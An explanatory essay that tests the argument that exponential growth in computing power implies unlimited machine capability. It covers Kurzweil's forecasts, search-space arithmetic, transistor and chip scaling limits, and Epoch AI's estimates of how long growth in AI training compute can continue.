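# Why growth in computing power cannot be extrapolated to unlimited capability: physical and algorithmic limits

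## The extrapolation argument and the arithmetic needed to test it

Compute is the amount of calculation that a task uses or that is available for it. The compute that a dollar buys has grown roughly exponentially for more than eighty years, meaning that it multiplies by about the same factor in each equal period. Trend extrapolation is forecasting on the assumption that such a rate will continue. Engineers routinely extrapolate over a few years, but some writers do so over a century, by which point the projected compute exceeds almost any given quantity.

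In its strongest form, the argument is that computing power grows exponentially and that what machines can do grows with it. Every ability would therefore have an arrival date, which could be predicted by estimating how much compute the ability requires and finding when the growth curve reaches that amount.

The extrapolation argument assumes that compute will keep growing exponentially (the supply premise) and that more compute will keep bringing more ability (the ability premise). Either premise can fail while the other holds. Chips, electricity or money could run short while every additional operation was still making machines more capable. Compute could also keep doubling for another century and still leave some tasks out of reach, because they need more operations than that growth would provide.

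### Kurzweil's dates

The best-known version of the extrapolation argument is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He then plotted how much computing speed $1,000 had bought in 49 twentieth-century calculating machines, fitted a curve and extended it. By his projection, computing power equal to one human brain would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. Computing power equal to all human brains combined would cost $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059.

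Kurzweil notes that an error in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matters to the forecast. If the brain needs a hundred times more compute than he thought, the date slips by fewer than seven doubling times. This is a strength of the argument, at least for abilities that need a fixed and moderate amount of compute.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil set 2045 as the date of the Singularity, his word for the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human minds to follow. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, traces the date directly to growth in hardware. Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing, so each year will add 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as all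 living human brains perform. By the mid-2040s, when he expects the Singularity, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second and each year will add a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts could see no reason why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity rather than parity with it, which Kurzweil projects a decade earlier.

The method has worked over shorter ranges. In Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, an interview with a venture capital firm, Kurzweil recalled using the curve to time his own inventions. He took up character recognition in the 1970s because it needs little calculation, and left speech recognition for the 1980s because it needs more. In 1999 he also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, a text conversation in which judges cannot tell it from a person. Most experts thought that was far too early, but Kurzweil reports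 in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to the same year. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he still expects AI's extension of human thought to "expand exponentially".

Kurzweil's 2001 essay calls brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", so he does not treat the ability premise as automatic. He expected the missing software to come from brain research, where he thought scanning tools would also improve exponentially, so his argument depends on a second extrapolation. AI Impacts objects that he never measures the pace of software progress in years, which leaves open whether the software will arrive on time. In the Bessemer interview, Kurzweil thought AI developers already had enough computing power but still lacked data and the algorithms to handle it. The trend in hardware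 prices cannot be used to predict when they will have either.

Kurzweil addresses critics' common objection that no exponential lasts, including their example of the rabbits that multiplied across Australia until food ran short. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then flattens near a limit. He counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the transistors on a chip, as the fifth such curve in computing, and expected it to end by 2019. He argued that the overall exponential continues because engineers move to a new technology when the old one flattens.

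He also estimates the ultimate limits of computation. The *Epilogue* (2005) of *The Singularity Is Near* gives 10^42 calculations per second for a cold one-kilogram computer and about 10^90 for the universe. It calls such levels "decidedly finite", though it goes on to speculate about spreading into other universes. In a set of questions and answers about the book, he says that there are limits, "but they're not very limiting". He is less definite about when they would matter. In 2001 he did not expect to approach them this century, but in the questions and answers he predicts that civilization will reach the computing limits of the solar system before the century ends.

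### What a doubling time implies

A quantity with a doubling time of T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which takes about 3.3 doublings.

| Doublings | Growth factor | Orders of magnitude | Years, doubling every 12 months | Years, doubling every 16 months | Years, doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
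| 10 | about 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 6 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 9 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 30 | 100 | 133 | 200 |

Small differences in T produce large differences in the forecast. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. In his 2024 book he put the doubling time for the price-performance of computing at about sixteen months, and wrote that a dollar by then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Doubling every year over those roughly eighteen years would have multiplied it by about 260,000.

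The forecast for 2023 slipped in the same way. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil puts the best recent machines at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000. That is a fortieth of the brain-equivalent he had expected, a delay of about seven years at sixteen months per doubling. This is respectable for a forecast made two decades ahead. But in 2001 he also thought the doubling time would keep shrinking, as it had from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by its end, and by his own later figure it has lengthened.

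### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

In his simplest model, Kurzweil assumes that computer power is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computer power. These assumptions give dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, so W grows exponentially.

If progress slows as W approaches a ceiling L, so that dW/dt = kW(1 − W/L), then W follows an S-curve. When W is at one percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is only one percent lower than it would be without a ceiling, a difference too small to notice in real data. If an exponential and the S-curve start together far below the ceiling, the S-curve is 9 percent below the exponential when the exponential reaches a tenth of L. When the exponential reaches L, the S-curve is at half of L. If the measurements scatter by a factor of two, as prices of very different machines easily might,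 an analyst could miss the bend until the technology had one doubling left.

Kurzweil (2007) told an audience that a short piece of an exponential looks like a straight line, which misleads people into linear forecasts. Similarly, the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential and misleads people into exponential forecasts. Kurzweil's answer is that a new technology takes over as each S-curve levels off, so growth continues. This fits the history of computing well, but it is based on four transitions, and the data for the current technology cannot show whether a fifth will come in time. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* adds the common complaint that he picked technologies that fit his law and passed over those that broke it, but the complaint is weaker because the review does not list the ones he left out.

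### One more step per doubling

Most of the objections so far concern the supply premise, but the ability premise also has a problem, which comes from counting.

A search space is the set of all candidate answers to a problem. A brute-force search tries every candidate without using any structure in the problem. Kurzweil gives an example from the early days of AI. The General Problem Solver, a 1959 program, built proofs by chaining axioms together. With ten axioms to choose from at each step, there are 10^20 possible twenty-step chains. The PDP-1, a computer of that period, performed about 100,000 operations per second, so at one operation per chain it would have taken some 32 million years to try them all. A 2023 Google cloud machine, at 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, would take about four seconds.

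This is in a way a success for extrapolation, but the PDP-1 could have checked every chain of five steps in the same four seconds. Over sixty-odd years, hardware became 260 trillion times faster, and the longest proof that a full search could cover in four seconds grew from five steps to twenty.

If a task of size n takes 2^n operations, and a computer performs S operations in the time allowed, the largest size it can handle is n = log2(S), the power to which 2 must be raised to give S. Doubling the speed adds one to this size, because log2(2S) = log2(S) + 1. A thousandfold speed-up adds about ten, and a billionfold speed-up adds about thirty. If speed doubles every T years, the largest solvable size after t years is its starting value plus t/T, so exponential growth in hardware speed gives linear growth in problem size.

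The straight line depends on the cost being exponential. For a task that takes n^2 operations, each doubling of speed multiplies the solvable size by about 1.4, and for one that takes n operations, it doubles the size. The cost also depends on the method as well as the task, so the straight line no longer applies if someone finds a method that needs far fewer than 2^n operations.

Kurzweil uses the same arithmetic against AI programs made of hand-written rules. A set of n rules has 2^n − 1 combinations in which something can go wrong, so each new rule roughly doubles the number of possible failures. He gives this as one reason such programs stopped improving.

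### Atoms and combinations

People tend to convey that a search space is hopelessly large by comparing it with the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80. Norvig (2016), in *On the (Small) Number of Atoms in the Universe*, points out that this number is very large as a count of things but rather small as a count of combinations, because combinations multiply with every new part. Seth Lloyd similarly notes in *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001) that 300 bits are enough to give every particle in the universe its own serial number, since 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90.

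A password of 40 characters is already in this range. A keyboard has roughly 100 characters, so there are 100^40 = 10^80 possible passwords. Norvig imagines a billion guessers on each of a trillion planets in each of a trillion galaxies, each guessing once per second since the birth of the universe. Their chance of having found the password by now is one in 10^29. Pictures reach this range with even fewer elements. A pixel in ordinary digital colour can take about 17 million values, so a picture of just 12 pixels has about 10^86 versions, a million times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

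What does exponential growth do to the password? More than one might expect. The Google machine of 2023, at a generous one operation per guess, would try about 8 × 10^26 passwords in a year. To cover all 10^80 in a year it would have to be faster by a factor of about 10^53, which is 176 doublings. At sixteen months each, that takes 235 years. A fixed target does fall to an exponential in the end, if the exponential lasts. (The owner of the password can add a 41st character, which costs the guesser another nine years.)

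Physics determines whether 176 more doublings are possible. The resulting machine would perform about 3 × 10^72 operations per second. At Kurzweil's own ceiling of 10^42 operations per second for a one-kilogram cold computer, it would weigh one and a half times as much as the Sun. This links the ability premise to the premise about supply, because a large enough search requires more computing power than anyone could supply.

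### Ceilings, forecasts and good answers

An upper bound is a value that nothing can exceed, though it may not be reachable. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd derived such bounds for a one-kilogram computer from the speed of light, the quantum scale and the strength of gravity. His upper bound on speed is about 10^51 operations per second, a billion times Kurzweil's figure, because he assumes the computer can turn all its matter into energy. Such a computer would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody has built one.

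A forecast, unlike a physical limit, states what value someone expects engineers to reach and when. Lloyd's limit rules out anything above 10^51 but gives no reason to expect any particular value below it. He describes Moore's law itself as "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Kurzweil's observation that the limits are very far away therefore shows that computing power has room to grow, but not that it will approach those limits. The same restriction applies to his critics. One calculation allots 10^120 operations to the entire observable universe, about 93 orders of magnitude more than the Google machine of 2023 performs in a year, and such a remote limit cannot be used to predict whether chips will stop improving next year.

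A problem with a very large search space can still be easy to solve. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, but anyone can sort one in a few minutes because sorting has structure that makes it unnecessary to try each order. Often a good answer is enough when finding the best one is infeasible. The General Problem Solver used heuristics, rules that quickly pick out promising candidates without guaranteeing the best, and Kurzweil says that they worked some of the time. Go has about 10^170 legal positions by Norvig's count, and machines mastered it after examining only a tiny fraction of them. The "one more step per doubling" result applies to exact answers found by exhaustive search, or by any other method that needs twice as much computation for each added step.

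For that reason it does little to undermine Kurzweil's date of 2029. If his estimate is anywhere near right, human brains do everything that humans do with about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, so no count of combinations can show that human-level ability is out of reach for a machine. The step from human-level ability to "anything" is the one that needs checking with numbers. This requires estimating how many operations transistors, AI training runs, the sunlight that reaches Earth and the observable universe could ever supply. It also requires working out how many operations the best known method needs for cipher keys, delivery routes and board games, and whether the user must have the exact answer. For AI models and Go programs, past measurements can also be used to estimate how much ability each tenfold increase in compute has added.

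## Transistor density since 1965: an exponential that slowed

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and their wiring. Manufacturers are still fitting more transistors on each chip in 2026, although Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. The number per chip is growing more slowly than it did at first, and smaller transistors no longer increase speed as much as they once did.

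### Moore's forecast and its revision

Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild and later co-founded Intel, asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a chip should carry to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. The best number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this projection on five data points. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports nine doublings in the following decade instead of the projected ten.

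Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth in components per chip into its causes. Doubling every year since 1959 had multiplied the number by about 65,000. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines allowed 32 times as many components in the same area. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design, including the use of space that earlier chips had given up to insulation and wiring. Designers can fill empty space only once, and he thought cleverness could add another factor of four at most. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two by about 1980, although the curve itself showed no sign of slowing.

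If the yearly doubling had continued from 65,000 per chip in 1975, a chip in 2026 would carry about 10^20 transistors. NVIDIA counts 336 billion on Rubin, its 2026 chip for AI data centres, which is about 400 million times fewer.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² | Years per doubling of density since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,250 | 12 | 188 | |
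| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 29,000 | 33 | 880 | 3.1 |
| 1989 | Intel 80486 | 1.2 million | 173 | 6,800 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 217 | 194,000 | 2.3 |
| 2008 | Intel Core i7 | 731 million | 263 | 2.8 million | 2.1 |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin | 336 billion | about 1,600 | about 210 million | 2.9 |

Rubin's area comes from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), which describes two joined pieces of silicon of around 800 square millimetres each. Over the 55 years in the table, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.0 years, as Moore expected in 1975. The number per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years, and larger chips made up the difference. Single chips are a rough measure of density, because designers pack some kinds of circuit more tightly than others. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) gives 208 billion transistors for Blackwell, which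 Nvidia introduced in 2024 and also built from two pieces of the maximum size. The increase from Blackwell to Rubin corresponds to density doubling every 2.9 years, which agrees with the table's last row.

Larger chips cannot offset the slower growth in transistor density for much longer, because a chip-printing machine can expose at most about 800 square millimetres at once.

### Dennard scaling and its end

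For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the scaling rule in 1974. A transistor uses power mainly when it switches, in proportion to C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance (the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second.

Suppose engineers make every length 1.4 times shorter. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, and each has 1.4 times less capacitance. Since the insulating layers are also thinner, a voltage 1.4 times lower produces the same electric field inside the transistor. The charge travels a shorter distance, so the clock can run 1.4 times faster. The first column of figures below shows that this denser, faster chip produces no more heat per square millimetre. The other two columns show what happens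 if the voltage stays the same.

| Multiplied by | Voltage falls | Voltage stays, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Supply voltages stopped falling in the mid-2000s, settling between 0.5 and 2 volts. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, traces this to the threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on. The supply voltage has to exceed the threshold by a safety margin, so engineers could keep lowering it only by lowering the threshold too. But a transistor with a low threshold never switches off completely. Each cut of 60 to 100 millivolts in the threshold lets roughly ten times as much current leak through the transistor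 when it is off. Temperature sets the lower end of that range, so making the transistor smaller does not help. Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate, the electrode that controls the transistor, because that insulation had thinned to a few atoms.

In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a processor that would have run at 4 GHz, or 4 billion cycles per second, because its heat required awkward cooling. The chip industry's joint roadmap first forecast 10 GHz for the 45-nanometre generation of chips, which includes the 2008 Core i7 in the table. Markov notes that these chips ran at 3 to 4 GHz. He blames such misses on forecasters who assumed solutions long before anyone had developed them.

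Transistor counts kept growing after 2004, but programs that must carry out their steps one after another have gained far less from that growth than such programs did before.

### Where the growth went

Chip makers used the new transistors to do more things at once. Two cores (complete processors on one chip) running at half speed can do the work of one at full speed using less power, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. This helps only if the work can be divided among the cores. If a twentieth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than 20 times faster, a limit called Amdahl's law.

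Graphics processors, or GPUs, have thousands of small cores that apply the same instruction to different data. They were designed for images, but they also suit AI models, which spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, a task that is very easy to divide among cores. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), reports that the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models rose 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024.

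The largest contribution, a factor of 32, came from shorter numbers. AI models tolerate a lot of rounding, and a circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is far smaller than one for 32-bit numbers. Specialised instructions contributed another factor of 12.5. Fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), twenty times the energy of a single multiplication and addition. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers uses over 100 picojoules for arithmetic, so the overhead is minor by comparison. Skipping some multiplications by zero doubled the speed, and so did making the chip larger.

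Better manufacturing, including all the shrinking from the 28-nanometre to the 4-nanometre generation, contributed a factor of three, or about 13 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. This probably understates density's contribution, because the new multiplying circuits needed room on the chip. Still, the contrast with the Dennard years is plain. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023) reports Dally's view that engineers a generation ago could rely on the physics of smaller chips, whereas each new processor now needs fresh inventions.

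The 5,000-fold figure also overstates the trend, since a 4-bit operation does less than a 32-bit one. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) object to such mixed comparisons in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* and track each number format separately across 102 chips released from 2007 to 2025. They find that peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit trend uses 32-bit speeds for chips before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, so it still includes one switch to shorter numbers. Both rates are faster than Moore's law, but chip prices also doubled about every five years, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41 percent a year, doubling every two years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor, doubled only every 3.4 years, so programs that move a lot of data fall increasingly short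 of peak speed.

Chip performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its measure weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it and multiplies operations by the length of the numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave the same 49 percent rate in November 2026. The growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar was close to flat until mid-2024, and a curve fitted that June would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

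Neither study isolates the effect of denser transistors. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they measured will last, because many of the gains came from short-term measures such as using shorter numbers and joining pieces of silicon. Numbers that have shrunk from 32 bits to 4 can be halved in length only twice more, to a single bit.

### Atoms and factories

Markov puts the floor set by the spacing of atoms at about one device per nanometre, even for radical designs. In a flat layer that would be 10^12 devices per square millimetre, nearly 5,000 times Rubin's density. This leaves about 12 doublings, or 35 years at the recent pace. (Rubin's "3-nanometre" process is a trade name. The average transistor on it takes up a square about 70 nanometres wide.)

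Heat would become a problem well before that. Kumar (2015), in *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law*, considered switches 1.5 nanometres wide, each using the least energy that physics allows for one bit. Packed side by side and switching as fast as they could, they would give off 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre, about 600 times as much as the surface of the Sun. Designers could run them more slowly, but that would waste much of the gain in density. Kumar expected shrinking to reach its limits between 2045 and 2055.

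Rising costs may halt the growth in transistor density even sooner. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. A leading factory now costs some $20 billion, which only a huge market can repay. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk cites industry estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28-nanometre generation. Moore's 1965 forecast was about the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least. If the estimates are right, Moore's law in its original sense ended some fifteen years ago, and the later gains per dollar came from doing more with each transistor.

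### When "it has always continued" is good evidence

Skeptics of extrapolation can point out that each of these trends ended: the yearly doubling in the 1970s, the rise in clock speed around 2004, and apparently the fall in cost per transistor in 2011. Defenders can answer that another source of growth took over each time, and that people who announced the end of growth usually did so too early.

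Defenders of extrapolation can cite many past forecasts of limits as too pessimistic. A 1999 analysis held that wiring would stop designers from scaling up beyond modules of about 50,000 standard cells, each made of one to three basic circuits. By 2010, better layout software had made that limit much less important. Markov himself repeated a forecast that 99 percent of a chip would soon have to stay switched off to avoid overheating. Nvidia instead let its best chips draw more power, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. The Asterisk essay calculated that GPT-5 might not appear until 2040 if memory speed remained the bottleneck, but OpenAI released it in 2025.

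Markov's best example of a limit that engineers got around is the printing of circuits. Manufacturers make circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon, and light cannot form a sharp image of details much smaller than its wavelength. For the lasers in use, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, the standard formula gives a smallest feature of about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers nevertheless used them for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations, and later for 14. They lit the pattern from an angle and distorted it on purpose, so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. They also split dense patterns over several exposures. The formula still held, but it describes a single plain image, and manufacturers only needed the right pattern on the silicon.

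Engineers also found a way around the leaking insulation under the gate. They raised the silicon into a thin fin and wrapped the gate around it, which controls the current better and allows thicker insulation. In both cases the limit applied to one way of making something, and engineers could look for another way.

The voltage limit comes from the thermal motion of electrons at room temperature, which affects every ordinary silicon transistor whatever its shape. In two decades, nobody has restored the old scaling, in which voltage fell as transistors shrank. Growth continued only in the number of operations chips could run at once, rather than in the speed of each operation. This suited AI very well but did little for work that has to run in sequence.

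Past success in getting around limits is therefore good evidence of further progress when the next obstacle is specific to one method, alternatives already work in the laboratory, and the physical limit is still far away. Under those conditions, it supports expecting better chips for another decade or so, but hardly supports a particular doubling time. It is poor evidence about a century. Markov mentions calculations from basic physics that would give Moore's law 150 or even 600 more years, but calls them too loose to constrain practical computers. The size of atoms sets a much closer limit, which printing finer lines does not change. Growth lasting a century would have to come from something other than smaller transistors, and the history of transistors provides little evidence of how fast that would improve.

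## Computing used to train AI models: how long fivefold yearly growth can last

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, acquires its abilities in training, a long calculation that adjusts billions of internal numbers (its parameters) until the model predicts text well. Researchers measure this calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 count, the compute used to train frontier models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It doubles every 5.2 months, while the performance per dollar of AI chips takes 1.7 years to double. Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending, and training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year.

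The largest training run of known size produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates it at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and still listed it as the record in September 2026. If the trend had continued, someone would by now have completed a run of nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Perhaps someone has, but according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), there is little data on closed models after early 2025, so the evidence for the fivefold rate is much weaker after that point.

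Even the older figures are rough. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's test scores and is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It listed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one list and at 2.1 × 10^26 in a later table. At fivefold yearly growth, a threefold error shifts a model by only about eight months along the trend.

Labs may also have chosen not to set a new record for training compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes labs spending much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a long training run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any model before it, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

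### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI has split the growth since 2018 into its parts, using models that ranked among the ten largest of their time.

| What grew | Growth per year | Share of the total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a run | 1.69-fold | about 40% |
| Length of a run | 1.53-fold | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | about 27% |

Multiplied together, these rates give 3.6-fold yearly growth, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth in total compute over the same period. The two results differ because developers often publish only one or two of the figures.

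Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) cites a theoretical estimate that AI hardware can improve at least another 50-fold, enough for about eleven years at the rate in the table. Training runs can lengthen much less. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year among frontier language models since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that a run longer than about nine months no longer makes economic sense.

A lab that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can start training now with today's chips and methods, or wait for better ones and have less time to use them. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, and the lab keeps the ones it started with, a run of length L ending on that date provides effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year and that hardware performance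 per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, which together make a factor of about four. Then g is 1.4 per year and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

If the trend continues, runs will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90 percent range from August 2025 to September 2029. A two-year run is physically possible, but a competitor who started later would overtake it. Faster progress in algorithms lowers the limit further. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length for a run would be less than six months.

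Training runs may have already stopped getting longer. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI noted recent accounts of frontier runs settling at around two months, compared with nearly five on the fitted trend. If run lengths stay flat, yearly growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold unless labs add chips faster than before.

### A doubling share of the world's chips

The computing capacity that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs that grow fivefold a year without getting longer therefore need twice as large a share of the supply each year. Starting at 1 percent, the share would reach 16 percent after four years, 64 percent after six and 100 percent after log2(100) = 6.6 years. Starting at 0.1 percent would add only 3.3 years.

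The real starting point is higher. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI capacity while it was under way. If that share doubled every year, one run would need all the world's AI chips around the start of 2031. No lab could get that many, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate put the most one run could plausibly use at about 26 percent. With yearly doubling, a run would reach that share in early 2029.

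So far, the leading labs have grown faster than the industry partly by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five labs with the most compute together probably had less than half. Recommendation systems, image generators and smaller developers used much of the rest. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent between them and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would hold about 80 percent within five years.

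After that, the labs could grow only as fast as total production. Fourfold yearly growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even with better chips. This spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Seven doublings would take it past total world output, unless AI made the economy grow enormously faster. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when the headroom runs out, since labs can keep adding chips at constant spending and train new models on the compute they already have.

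### The 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that training runs as large as 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, given what suppliers could provide. Fourfold yearly growth, its estimate of the trend at the time, would lead to the same size. Such a run would use more computing than GPT-4's by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote barely coherent text.

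| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | What Epoch AI assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100 chips |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | delays on present-day hardware |

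The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity. A token is a word or part of a word, and latency is the delay before a result is available.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, lower-precision numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Power would then need to increase about 200-fold, to about 6 gigawatts, roughly what six very large aluminium smelters use. If runs don't get longer, the figure is about 17 gigawatts.

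US data centres could draw about 40 gigawatts in 2024, and growth of 15 percent a year would bring that to 90 by 2030. Other uses would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would get a third of this and could devote 80 percent of its share to one training run, or 8 gigawatts. The difficulty is delivering energy, not finding it, since ten gigawatts is less than a ten-millionth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A new transmission line takes about ten years, and new power plants were waiting about five years for permission to connect to the US grid.

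Chip supply looked a little less restrictive. The planned run would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's central estimate was that 100 million could be available for it. The main shortages were in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and in the advanced packaging that joins the two. Etching the silicon was less of a constraint, since H100 production in 2024 took only about 5 percent of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips.

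The data estimate assumes that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and that the model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule for using compute efficiently (the Chinchilla rule). Substituting D/20 for N gives 0.3 × D² FLOP, so ten times as much text supports a run a hundred times as large. The roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text on the indexed web would support about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. The planned run would need about 800 trillion tokens.

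Images and video could fill the gap, though nobody knows how much a language model learns from them. Developers can also have models write the training data and keep only what passes a check, such as computer code that runs correctly. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, this would about double the compute needed for a given result, setting the trend back five months. According to the 2025 report, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 turned an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of practice. A shortage of text therefore looks more likely to raise the compute needed than to stop progress, at least in subjects where answers are easy to check.

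### Why more chips cannot always shorten a run

Latency differs from the other constraints because spending more money does not directly remove it. A large language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. After the last layer, the computer compares the prediction with the real text, then works back through the stack to calculate how to adjust each parameter. The next training step cannot begin until those adjustments are made.

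Within a layer, many chips split each multiplication and then exchange their partial results. Epoch AI put the time to start a multiplication at 4.5 microseconds and the exchange among eight chips in one server at 9.2 microseconds. A layer has four multiplications in a row, and training passes through it forwards and backwards, so each layer takes at least 8 × 13.7, or about 110, microseconds. In a very large cluster the results must also travel between servers, which raises the minimum to about 400 microseconds, and chips that multiply faster would not reduce it.

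Developers get around much of the problem by handling a large batch of text in each step and averaging the adjustments. GPT-4's batches reportedly grew to 60 million tokens. Past a certain size, however, averaging over more text barely improves the adjustment, and extra chips do almost nothing useful. The shortest possible run is then

(tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × layers × time per layer.

By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 700 trillion parameters needs 1.4 × 10^16 training tokens, or 233 million batches. Finishing in nine months allows a tenth of a second per batch, which is enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds each. Epoch AI calculated that a model of this size, needing 6 × 10^31 FLOP, was about the largest that anyone could train in nine months if all data exchanges were as fast as those inside a single server.

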